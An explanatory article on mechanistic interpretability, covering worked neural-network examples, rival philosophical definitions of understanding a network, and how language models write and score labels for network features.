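# What counts as understanding a neural network

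## Why reading every weight does not explain a network

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying a few simple rules. What it does depends on the numbers it multiplies by, called *weights*. An automatic procedure called *training* adjusts the weights little by little until the network does well on example data. Networks made this way write text, label photographs and predict the shapes of proteins. Anyone with a copy of a network can read all its weights, but researchers disagree about what else a person would have to know to understand how it works.

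*Mechanistic interpretability*, the field most directly concerned with the question, studies the internal workings of networks to explain their behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name to Chris Olah, who coined it in 2020 for work on image-recognition networks. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of a network's inner parts from the usual practice at the time of highlighting the pixels that mattered most for an answer. Much of the field has since turned to language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

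### A network small enough to work by hand

The basic unit is the *neuron*. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a fixed number called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), an introductory text, calls the sum the neuron's score and the output its *activation*. A common function is *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

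Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons called A and B, and one output. All biases are zero. Neuron A has the weights 2 and −2, and neuron B has the weights −1 and 1. The output multiplies A's activation by 0.5 and B's by 1, and adds the two. For the inputs 3 and 5 the whole computation is:

- Neuron A: 2 × 3 + (−2) × 5 = 6 − 10 = −4, which ReLU turns into 0.
- Neuron B: (−1) × 3 + 1 × 5 = −3 + 5 = 2, which ReLU leaves at 2.
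- Output: 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2.

For the inputs 7 and 4 it is:

- Neuron A: 2 × 7 + (−2) × 4 = 14 − 8 = 6, which stays 6.
- Neuron B: (−1) × 7 + 1 × 4 = −7 + 4 = −3, which becomes 0.
- Output: 0.5 × 6 + 1 × 0 = 3.

The network computes the distance between its two inputs. When the first input is larger, neuron A's value is twice the difference, which the output halves, and neuron B's value is zero. When the second is larger, B's value is the difference and A's is zero. This description covers every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has tried. None of the six weights is labeled "distance", and a person could do all the multiplications above correctly without noticing that they compute it.

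### From two neurons to a language model

Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a *layer*, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Language models are mostly *transformers*, a design that cuts text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, each layer adds two contributions to the vector it receives, slightly simplified here:

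new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Each part adds its result to the vector, so the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus the results of all earlier parts. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*.

The attention output comes from several *attention heads*, which move information between tokens. Each head uses its weights to compute three shorter vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, turns the matches into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. An *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. It is a larger version of the two-neuron network, with one set of weights, a function such as ReLU, and then another set of weights. After the last layer, a final table of weights gives every token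 in the vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, for coming next. The token with the highest logit is the most probable continuation.

A person could do any one of these steps with a calculator, but large language models have billions or even trillions of weights.

### Designed training, undesigned results

Training a language model begins with random weights. The network receives a snippet of text and produces logits for the next word, and a separate algorithm nudges the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. The cycle repeats trillions of times, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. People write this procedure and choose the data, but nobody writes down how the finished network should add two numbers or find the subject of a sentence. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe that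 developers need to design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Barez and colleagues (2026) similarly write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The training code does not list the steps that the finished network takes, though it is short and some people would rather try to understand it than the weights.

In Quanta Magazine, Martin Wattenberg, a language-model researcher at Harvard University, compared working with neural networks to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works. Researchers have more access to a network than this comparison suggests. They can record every activation on any input, change any weight, and run the network again as often as they like.

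A group at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could look at the raw weights of a small network and identify its task. Other groups tested this kind of weight reading in November 2026. In *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (2026), a leading language model received the weights of 24 tiny networks and had to give each network's outputs on 16 inputs. It got every output right, compared with 29 per cent when it saw only the networks' shapes. It generated more text for larger networks, which suggests that it was working through the arithmetic step by step. A model that does this can predict what a tiny network will do, as anyone can with the example above, without necessarily having a shorter explanation of why.

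Networks that have learned a real task are harder to read. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, trained small networks to play three games that were not in the MIT experiments and gave GPT-6 Astra the weights, some seventeen thousand numbers, with no tools. In the network for Whac-A-Mole, a game of hitting moles as they pop out of holes, Astra correctly found nine holes in a three-by-three grid. It then described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, and mistook the whacking action for one that the player avoids. The layout is easier to find than the rules, since a person can also see it in a simple heatmap of the first layer's weights. Astra missed most of the game's mechanics, although in one of three runs on another game it did infer that the "up" and "down" actions fire shots.

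Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar split when Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, read image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. The model was good at local arithmetic but often misinterpreted what the numbers meant. It worked out from stored statistics that one network had stopped training after about three updates. However, it described a network that sorted satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs, and it named one output "frog" although the output's supporting feature was most active on trees. Ahmed suspects that the model guessed from memory of well-known public datasets. These were mostly single runs with one model, so they show that this kind of failure can happen but give little evidence of how common it is.

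There is good evidence that reading the weights can explain a network. GPT-6 Astra can also write a network's weights directly, without any training, and Goworek and colleagues asked two language models to turn one such network, which plays the arcade game Breakout, back into ordinary code. The resulting programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states they tested. The programs also showed how the network plays. Two neurons register the ball's direction, another four compute where it will come down, and the next layer moves the paddle there. But that network uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights. A network trained on the same game by trial and error uses nearly all of them, most of them small, and nobody has drawn up a plan of what each neuron does.

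Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, tested GPT-6 Astra much more widely, and let it write analysis programs and run each network up to 50 times. It passed all 448 test cases in which the weights alone settle the answer, such as finding the largest output a network can produce over a stated range of inputs. When the answer depended on real data that the model never saw, such as photographs, it passed 514 of 742 cases. Of its 243 failures overall, 241 involved networks with trained weights. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra did markedly better on a sample of the hardest tasks, so this limit is not fixed. The pattern makes sense, because weights determine everything a network computes, and a capable analyst can use them to give exact answers to exactly stated questions. But the question "How does it recognise a photograph of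 a dog?" is not yet exact, because nobody has said which parts and steps the answer should mention.

### Parts and tools

The neuron is the most obvious part of a network to study, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as a type of car and a type of flower. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*, and a single description will not fit it.

This is one reason much current work studies features instead. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among many neurons, and the further the activations extend along it, the more strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues allow more complicated shapes than a straight direction, and they require that changing the feature changes the related behaviour.

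A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that looks for features without being told which ones to expect. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and rebuilds each vector of activations h as a weighted sum:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the z values, which pushes nearly all of the z values to zero. Each vector is therefore rebuilt as a mixture of a few dictionary entries. Researchers have used this method to extract millions of features from large language models.

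A *probe* works in the opposite direction, starting from a property the researcher has chosen. It is a small classifier that learns to predict that property, such as whether a word is a verb, from the network's activations. If it succeeds, the property is *decodable*, meaning an outside observer can recover it, but the network may or may not use it. In the two-neuron network, a probe could easily learn which input is larger by checking which neuron is active, even though swapping the inputs doesn't change the output.

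*Ablation* means removing or neutralising a component to see what changes. With neuron A fixed at zero, the tiny network still gives the correct answer of 2 for the inputs 3 and 5, but for 7 and 4 its output drops from 3 to 0. Results from large networks can be harder to interpret, because other components sometimes compensate for the ablated one.

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activation with its value from another run. Neuron A has an activation of 6 on the inputs 7 and 4. Using that value in the run on 3 and 5 gives an output of 0.5 × 6 + 1 × 2 = 5, but the correct distance is 2. The size of the change measures how much the output depends on that component in that setting.

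A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. One well-studied circuit continues repeated sequences, so that after A B C A B a language model predicts C. An attention head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. At the second B, a later head attends to the position holding that information and raises the logit of C.

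### Interpretation and understanding

Suppose a researcher looks through thousands of photographs and finds that one component of an image network is active when there is a dog in the picture. "Responds to dogs" is an *interpretation*, a human-readable description of the component that may be true, false or incomplete. Sharkey and colleagues treat every interpretation as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and the "frog" output in Ahmed's experiment shows why.

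Even if the description is true, it leaves out how the component computes its response and how later layers use it. The component might combine signals for ears, snouts and fur, or it might depend on leashes and lawns, which often appear in the same photographs. To find out, someone has to trace which earlier components feed it and how the weights combine them. Later layers might use the response to raise the logit for "dog" or to lower the one for "cat", or they might not use it at all. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) borrows the terms *receptive field* for what a unit is sensitive to and *projective field* for its effect on the output. "Responds to dogs" roughly describes the receptive field but not the projective field.

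*Understanding*, by contrast, is knowledge of how a network's parts and operations produce its behaviour. An experiment can go beyond naming and still fall short of understanding. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns that an intervention may prove that a component matters to an outcome without revealing which operation it performs. If ablating the dog component makes the network worse at recognising dogs, the component matters, but it could be detecting the animal, passing on a signal from elsewhere, or suppressing a competing answer. The account of the two-neuron network leaves no such doubt, because it gives each neuron's operation, how the output uses it, and the result for every possible input. Nobody has an account like that for a large language model, and researchers disagree about how close an explanation must come to it to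 count as understanding.

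## Rival definitions of understanding

People often feel that they understand something when they do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes the psychologist Frank Keil's argument that many of us think we know how pedalling drives a bicycle forward but are wrong. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel was wary of judging explanations by the understanding they give, because a bad explanation can satisfy a listener as well as a good one. Later philosophers separated the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, so they must say what a person who understands something must have. Philosophers and interpretability researchers have offered at least five answers.

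### Four test cases

The cases all use the two-neuron network that computes the distance between two numbers, with a third neuron, C, added. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 99, which makes 10,000 possible pairs. Neuron C subtracts 94 from the first input and applies ReLU, and the network adds the result to its output. When the first input is 94 or less, C is zero and the output is the distance. When the first input is 97, C is 3 and the output is 3 too high.

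- A complete lookup table: someone has a list of all 10,000 pairs with the network's output for each.
- Labels without predictions: someone knows that A is the "first is larger" neuron, B the "second is larger" neuron and C the "very large first number" neuron, but cannot work out the output for a new pair.
- A black box that is always right: someone has a sealed program that gives the network's output for any pair, and has no idea how the program or the network works.
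- A simple account that is right on 95 per cent of inputs: someone knows what neurons A and B compute and how the output combines them, but has never noticed C. This person always expects the distance, and is right for 9,500 of the 10,000 pairs.

### Using knowledge of mechanisms

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding how a network makes its decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals, such as controlling the network more precisely or designing a better one. Researchers usually gain this knowledge by breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing those hypotheses. If a test fails, they must revise either the hypotheses or the division into parts.

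Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example of what such knowledge can do. CLIP is an image network trained to match pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this, and a method that highlights the important part of the picture would only have pointed at the label. The researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these neurons can see why the label changes the classification and can expect other labels to do the same.

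The lookup table and the sealed program predict perfectly but give their owners no knowledge of mechanisms, so the owners do not understand the network on this definition. The person with the labels cannot predict anything, but under the definition, other practical goals can take the place of prediction. If this person used the label of neuron C to find it and switch it off, they would have corrected the network and would have some claim to understanding it.

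The definition also sets no threshold for how accurate predictions must be. Someone who has missed neuron C can estimate a typical output well enough, but would put the network's largest possible output at 99 when it is 104. Whether the 95 per cent account is good enough therefore depends on what it is for, and people disagree about whether practical goals belong in the definition.

Another objection is that "mechanism" is unclear. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field does not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that philosophers of science already have a usable one. Under this definition, a mechanism is a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon, and a description of it shows how the phenomenon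 arises from causal interactions among the parts. A bare list of parts therefore does not qualify, but the definition does not specify which parts to look for.

### Having a causal explanation

Another view makes understanding depend on having the right kind of explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that people understand something when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. They set four conditions that an explanation of a network must meet to count as mechanistic interpretability:

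- It is *model-level*. It explains the network itself, such as why a language model gives one token a higher probability than another, and leaves aside the larger system of prompts, tools and other models in which the network may work.
- It is *ontic*, meaning that it refers only to real things. "The aether pushed a bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes causes and effects, but there is no aether.
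- It is *causal-mechanistic*. It goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "All metals expand when heated" states a law. An explanation of why a metal rod expands would add that its atoms vibrate harder and so move further apart.
- It is *falsifiable*, so some possible observation would show that it is wrong.

The causal condition also excludes correlations, such as the one between ice-cream sales and shark attacks, and statements of purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood".

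Ayonrinde and Jaburi further claim that networks contain explanations which researchers can extract. They reason that training data reflect regularities in the world, so a network that does well on unseen data must have learned some of these regularities and must hold them in its internal structure. They call the ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of this structure its *ur-explanation*. A researcher's explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. This is stricter than *behavioural faithfulness*, which requires only the same outputs. For example, suppose a researcher explains the original two-neuron network by saying that it subtracts one number from the other, squares the result and takes the square root. For the inputs 7 and 4, this explanation gives the correct output of 3, but its intermediate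 values are 3 and 9. In the network, neuron A has the value 6, because its weights double the difference before the output halves it, and neuron B has the value 0.

To support the claim, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the argument that scientific theories predict new observations so well that it would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. They apply the same reasoning to what a successful network has learned. This gives some reason to think there is structure to find, but less reason to think people could grasp it, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat as an open conjecture. They also accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules.

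A network may also have more than one ideal explanation. Williams and colleagues doubt that networks have a single natural set of parts. A biologist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as one step, or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane, and both descriptions are true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ur-explanation is unique, but they agree that the best explanation for a given person depends on that person's concepts, aims and need for precision. These positions are compatible if there is one full account and people need different summaries of it. The choice of summary then matters a great deal, since nobody can hold the full account of a large network in mind.

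A more general dispute is whether understanding requires a chain without gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the philosopher Bradford Skow, in which someone knows that litmus paper turned red because it touched acid, but not how acid changes the colour. Skow holds that this person does not yet understand why the paper turned red. Others reply that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding. People chopping onions seem to understand why their eyes are watering, even if they know nothing about the chemistry. A compromise is that they understand a little, and that only full understanding requires a chain without gaps.

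The sealed program fails Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions because it predicts without explaining. They compare such a prediction to an oracle's prophecy, which people can trust only because of the oracle's record. The lookup table fails for the same reason. The labels refer to real neurons but give no steps, as in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of saying that a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms. The 95 per cent account gives the steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness relative to a range of inputs, so the account is faithful for first inputs up to 94, but above 94 it omits one of the causes.

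### Having a short description that generalises

In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld defined understanding by comparing two people, without mentioning causes. One person understands something better than the other, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. They must also have some idea of which information is relevant.

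Wilkenfeld's main example is a student who memorised a long proof in logic before an exam. If the student had forgotten one line, even a trivial one, he would have been lost. A logician remembers only the general plan of the proof and the rules of the system, and can rebuild the rest. To measure how short a representation is, Wilkenfeld borrows the idea of *minimum description length* from statistics:

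total length = length of the rule + length of the data described with the help of the rule

The lookup table for the example network has 10,000 entries and no rule. The rule "the output is the distance", together with a list of the 500 exceptions, is far shorter. The rule "the output is the distance, plus any amount by which the first number exceeds 94" is shorter still, because it needs no list.

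One objection is that a computer can compress a file without helping anyone understand its contents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise this point about zip files and conclude that only some compressions are explanations. Wilkenfeld answers that the definition concerns representations that a person can unpack and use. For instance, logicians can build a whole system from a single basic operation, but most people find that system harder to work with than one with several operations, so having fewer operations does not help them understand.

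The absence of causes is more of a problem for the study of networks. Someone could know the short formula for the example network's outputs and never have heard of neurons A, B and C. Wilkenfeld defends leaving causes out by arguing that people understand mathematics, where nothing causes anything. He can also reply that the context decides which kind of information is useful, and that a formula for the outputs alone is little help to someone asking how the network arrives at them. With that addition, the definition comes close to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's, except in the case of a network that has memorised thousands of unrelated answers. A complete causal account of that network might have to be about as long as the list of answers, so it could be perfectly faithful and still give almost no understanding in Wilkenfeld's sense.

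Memorising a lookup table gives little understanding on this definition. Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart, but says his understanding of multiplication lies in being able to get the same answers by repeated addition. He also concludes that people who know only which button starts a prediction program do not understand much. This does not count against scientists who use computers, because a scientist whose computer has just frozen still knows what kind of result to expect and how to obtain it.

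The 95 per cent account does well because it generates thousands of correct outputs from one sentence. Wilkenfeld prefers simple rules with some error because measurements contain random noise, and a complicated curve drawn through every point copies the noise and then predicts new points badly. This reason applies only partly to neural networks. Neuron C adds exactly the same amount whenever the network receives the same input, so the missing 5 per cent is part of what the network does.

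### Answering at three levels

Both the formula for the outputs and the account of the neurons seem to contain something worth knowing. David Marr, who studied vision, offered a way to keep them apart in 1982. Marr distinguished three levels at which one can analyse a system that processes information:

- The *computational* level concerns the problem the system solves and why that is the appropriate problem. The two-neuron network finds the distance between two numbers.
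- The *algorithmic* level concerns how the system represents its inputs and outputs and by what steps it gets from one to the other. The network takes the difference in both directions, discards the negative result and passes on the other.
- The *implementation* level concerns what carries out these steps. In the example, this means the six weights and the ReLU function, and below them the computer chip.

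Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, apply the levels to trained networks and warn against two easy mistakes. The first is to describe the training instead of the trained network. Earlier writers had described a game-playing network's goal as maximising reward, its algorithm as the learning procedure, and its implementation as the choices made in the software. This description can be correct without identifying what the trained network represents. The second mistake is to call the network's vectors its representations and its whole calculation its algorithm. That is true of every network, so it doesn't explain how any particular one works. To say more, researchers need *semantic interpretation*, which identifies the properties a network represents, and *algorithmic interpretation*, which identifies the operations it performs on them.

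Marr's levels are a framework, but they become a demanding definition if understanding requires an answer at each level. The person with the labels knows part of the semantic interpretation but not the algorithm. The lookup table records what the network does for every input but does not identify the problem the network solves, and the sealed program reveals even less. For networks, the bottom level is easy because researchers can already read every weight, but they still lack answers at the two levels above.

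At the top level, whether the 95 per cent account is right depends on what problem the network solves. If the problem is to find distances, the account describes it correctly and neuron C is a defect, but if the problem is whatever function the network actually computes, the account describes it wrongly. An engineer who builds a calculator can say what it is for. Nobody chose the steps inside a trained network, so researchers have to infer what problem a part of it solves, and if their guess is too simple, they may dismiss real behaviour as errors.

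A second objection is that three levels may be too few. Williams and colleagues point out that mechanisms in the life sciences are nested, from ecosystems down to molecules, and that researchers choose a level to suit their question. This objection is weak if Marr's levels are kinds of question rather than sizes of the thing being studied, because one can ask what a single neuron, a circuit or a whole network computes, by what steps, and with what weights.

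### Reasoning with a theory

A person could have correct answers at every level and still need to look them up each time. The philosopher Henk de Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, holds that understanding a phenomenon means being able to use a theory to predict how it will behave. The crucial condition is that the theory is intelligible, not that it is true. According to a test quoted in *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review of de Regt's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". An explanation that gives understanding must rest on such a theory, agree with the observations and not contradict itself.

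Someone who knows that the original two-neuron network computes a distance can see at once that swapping the inputs or adding ten to both will not change the output, while someone who can only multiply by the weights has to work through every case. The lookup table, the labels and the sealed program all fail this test because none of them gives a person a theory to reason with.

*A contextual approach to scientific understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2005) argues that scientists in different contexts find different theories intelligible, and that this can change over time. A physicist might therefore understand a network from an explanation in terms of waves and frequencies, while a lawyer might not. Understanding is still more than a feeling on this view, because the physicist has a skill that the lawyer lacks and that others can check.

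The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a "just-so story", an explanation made up to fit the known facts, could be intelligible, consistent and in agreement with the observations. De Regt has a partial defence. He excludes intelligent design, for example, because its principles do not let anyone construct specific explanations that fit the evidence. The reviewer doubts that the loose principles of some accepted social sciences would pass the same test. The objection is serious for neural networks because a researcher can easily invent a plausible story about a component after seeing a few examples. But networks are also unusually easy to test, so a story has to yield many correct predictions that its author did not have in mind.

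De Regt's account allows strictly false theories to give understanding, and the philosopher Catherine Elgin defends this view at length. A review of her book *True Enough* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains her idea of "felicitous falsehoods". For example, astronomers calculate the paths of planets as if each planet were a single point, and the ideal gas model ignores the real shape of molecules. Elgin holds that such accounts give understanding because they draw attention to the features that matter, and that they need only be true enough for the purpose. She also sees understanding as partly a skill in using the information one has.

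Critics accept the examples but describe them differently. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* argues that the falsehoods only help people towards understanding and do not provide it themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Strevens thinks a good idealisation shows which factors make no difference. For example, physicists can set the long-range forces between gas molecules to zero because those forces hardly affect the behaviour they want to explain.

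Strevens's view is useful for judging the 95 per cent account. Ignoring neuron C is a harmless idealisation for first inputs up to 94, where C contributes nothing. Above 94, ignoring it makes the answer wrong. The percentage alone does not show whether an account is true enough, because the remaining 5 per cent may be scattered and trivial or may contain the cases someone is worried about. Later measures of how complete an explanation is have the same problem.

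### Where the definitions disagree

| Definition | Lookup table | Labels only | Black box | 95 per cent account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using knowledge of mechanisms: Sharkey and colleagues | No | Only if the labels serve another practical goal | No | Yes, if accurate enough for the goal |
| Causal explanation: Ayonrinde and Jaburi | No | No | No | Yes, for the inputs where its steps match |
| Short description: Wilkenfeld | Very little | No | Very little | Yes, to a high degree |
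| An answer at each of Marr's levels | No | No | No | Nearly, but the algorithm lacks a step |
| Reasoning with a theory: de Regt | No | No | No | Yes, if it fits the observations well enough |

A black box that perfectly predicts a network's behaviour would count as understanding the network only if behaviour is all there is to understand. Davies and Khakzar compare this position to behaviourism, which explained people's actions by stimulus and response and left out their thoughts. Psychologists gave up behaviourism in the 1960s, partly because it could not account for how people learn a language, but Davies and Khakzar believe that most research on deep learning still assumes that behaviour is all there is to understand. A perfect predictor would still be very useful, since its owner could use it to foresee any mistake the network was going to make. But the owner would have to check each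 input separately, without knowing which inputs to check.

### Whether philosophy can settle the terms

Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should routinely work with philosophers on questions like these. One of their examples is the word "feature", which researchers use both for something inside a network, such as a direction in its activations, and for something in the world, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the *vehicle* of a representation and the second its *content*. The distinction separates two easily confused questions: what a network represents, and which part of the network represents it.

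Their best evidence is the recent history of research on *introspection*, the ability of a language model to report on its own internal states. Early studies measured only whether a model's reports were accurate. Philosophers pointed out that a model could give accurate reports by inference, since it was trained on a great deal of text about systems like itself, and they proposed ways to control for this. A joint team then tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. After a later experiment at Anthropic, two researchers distinguished noticing a change in one's internal state from knowing what the change was, and argued that the experiment had shown only the first.

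One objection is that interpretability researchers could do this thinking themselves. Williams and colleagues agree that some do, but reply that philosophers know a large literature whose ideas others would otherwise have to reinvent. The history of introspection research supports their reply, because the new distinctions led to better experiments. That history is weaker evidence that philosophy can settle what "understanding" means, since philosophers still disagree about whether understanding is anything more than knowing a correct explanation, and whether people need a prior idea of understanding to judge which explanations are good.

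Williams and colleagues favour *explanatory pluralism*, the view that different aims call for different explanations, and so do not expect a single winner. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Researchers who accept this can still disagree about whether a particular network has been understood, but they would first have to say which of these abilities they mean.

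## What a label on a component claims

A typical sparse autoencoder has between about 16,000 and 262,000 features, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). A feature means nothing to a person without a description, and people cannot read through examples for that many features, so language models now write and grade most of the labels.

### How a component gets its name

The method dates from 2023, when researchers at OpenAI had one language model describe the neurons of another. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a typical recent version:

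1. *Collect examples.* The researchers run text through the network and record how active each feature is. For each feature they take up to ten passages with the strongest activations, and five more from each quarter of the range of activations above zero. A passage is one token and up to 32 tokens before it.
2. *Summarise them.* A language model reads the passages and writes one sentence about what they have in common.
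3. *Score the summary.* A second language model receives only that sentence and some new passages from different articles. The feature is active in up to 50 of them and inactive in another 50, chosen at random. The model has to predict which are which.

Two language models take turns writing labels and scoring each other's. The score measures how well a reader who knows only the label can predict when the feature is active.

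The passages chosen in the first step limit what the label can mention. A feature may have one meaning at its strongest activations and others at weaker ones. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) quotes a 2023 passage in which Anthropic's researchers suspected that their own features behaved this way. In many older studies, people saw only the inputs that activated a component most and rated how well a label fitted them. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) objects that such ratings ignore weaker activations and cannot show whether other inputs matching the label would activate the component.

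### Five claims in one word

Researchers say that a component *fires* on an input when its activation is above some threshold, often zero. Suppose someone gives the label "dog" to a component of an image network. That person could be making any of five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- *It fires on dogs.* Photographs of dogs activate it more often than other photographs do. A small sample of each is enough to show this.
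- *It fires only on dogs.* To test this, researchers need a sample of everything that activates the component, weakly as well as strongly.
- *It fires on every dog.* This takes photographs of dogs that somebody collected without looking at the component, because the inputs that activate it cannot reveal the dogs it misses.
- *It stands for dogs.* Photographs of empty lawns and of dogs on sofas help to show whether it follows the dogs or their usual surroundings.
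- *Later layers use it as a sign of a dog.* This needs an experiment that changes the component, such as ablation.

People disagree about what "stands for" requires. Ronge and colleagues adopt a definition by Timo Freiesleben, under which part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept appears in the input and changing it alters the concept's role in the network's prediction. Under this definition, observing when a component fires is not enough to show that it stands for dogs. Many researchers use "represents" more loosely, for any component that reliably tracks a property.

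Even the weakest claim a label makes can be false. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, described another as instructions for web development, but texts about web development did not activate it either. It responded to one programming language, Dart. Both labels are natural guesses from a handful of examples, since "hates" is a third-person verb and programmers do use Dart to build websites.

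### Precision and recall

Two numbers separate "only on dogs" from "on every dog". *Precision* is the share of the component's firings that are on dogs, and *recall* is the share of dogs on which it fires. Take an invented test set of 10,000 photographs:

| | Dog | No dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component fires | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Component is silent | 420 | 9,380 | 9,800 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

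The precision is 180 / 200 = 90 per cent, and the recall is 180 / 600 = 30 per cent. Someone who looked only at photographs that activate the component would find dogs in nine out of ten, but would not learn that the component misses most dogs.

The missed dogs also barely lower the score under the usual procedure, which uses 50 photographs on which the component fires and 50 on which it is silent. A reader given the label "dog" predicts that the component fires whenever a photograph shows a dog. About 45 of the 50 firing photographs show dogs, so the reader gets those right. Only 420 of the 9,800 silent photographs show dogs, so about two of the 50 do, and the reader gets the other 48 right. The label therefore scores about 93 out of 100.

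Now compare two other labels. Suppose 200 of the photographs show a dog on grass and the component fires on 175 of them, while 2,000 show an animal of some kind and it fires on 190. A common way to combine precision and recall is the F1 score, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Score on 50 firing and 50 silent photographs |
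|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 95% | 9.5% | 17% | 88 |
| Dog | 90% | 30% | 45% | 93 |
| Dog on grass | 87.5% | 87.5% | 88% | 94 |

"Dog on grass" is clearly the best description, but "animal" has the highest precision, because a broader label covers more of whatever activates the component. "Dog" and "dog on grass" differ by one point on the usual score. Dogs are rare among the photographs that don't activate the component, so a random sample of 50 contains too few of them to show that "dog" is too broad.

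Harder examples help expose labels that are too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also tests each label on passages where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. In the dog example, if the 50 photographs where the feature is inactive all showed dogs indoors, "dog" would score 45 and "dog on grass" would still score 94.

This weakness affects real components too. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, took components from image and language networks with labels that fitted them, and made each label too broad by adding random inputs until it covered twice as many. A good scoring method should then give a lower score. Balanced accuracy, which weighs firing and silent inputs equally as in the example above, fell noticeably for only 54 per cent of the components, while the F1 score fell for more than 99 per cent. The team also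 made labels too narrow by removing half of the inputs they covered. Of 18 scoring methods, only five passed both tests. (Their paper swaps the names precision and recall, because it asks how well the label predicts the component.)

Oikarinen and colleagues' result explains why another group found in 2023 that some of OpenAI's neuron labels with very high scores had fairly low F1 scores. OpenAI scored its labels on a sample in which half the inputs were among those that activated the neuron most strongly, and the result shows that this kind of sampling fails to detect labels that are too broad.

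### What tests of labels have found

Ronge and colleagues examined published features of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. Another language model had written the features' labels. Some labels fitted their features well. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Its activation rose step by step across four groups of sentences that ranged in topic from physics to cappuccino. Labels for sadness, for lists and for the phrase "would have" also fitted their features.

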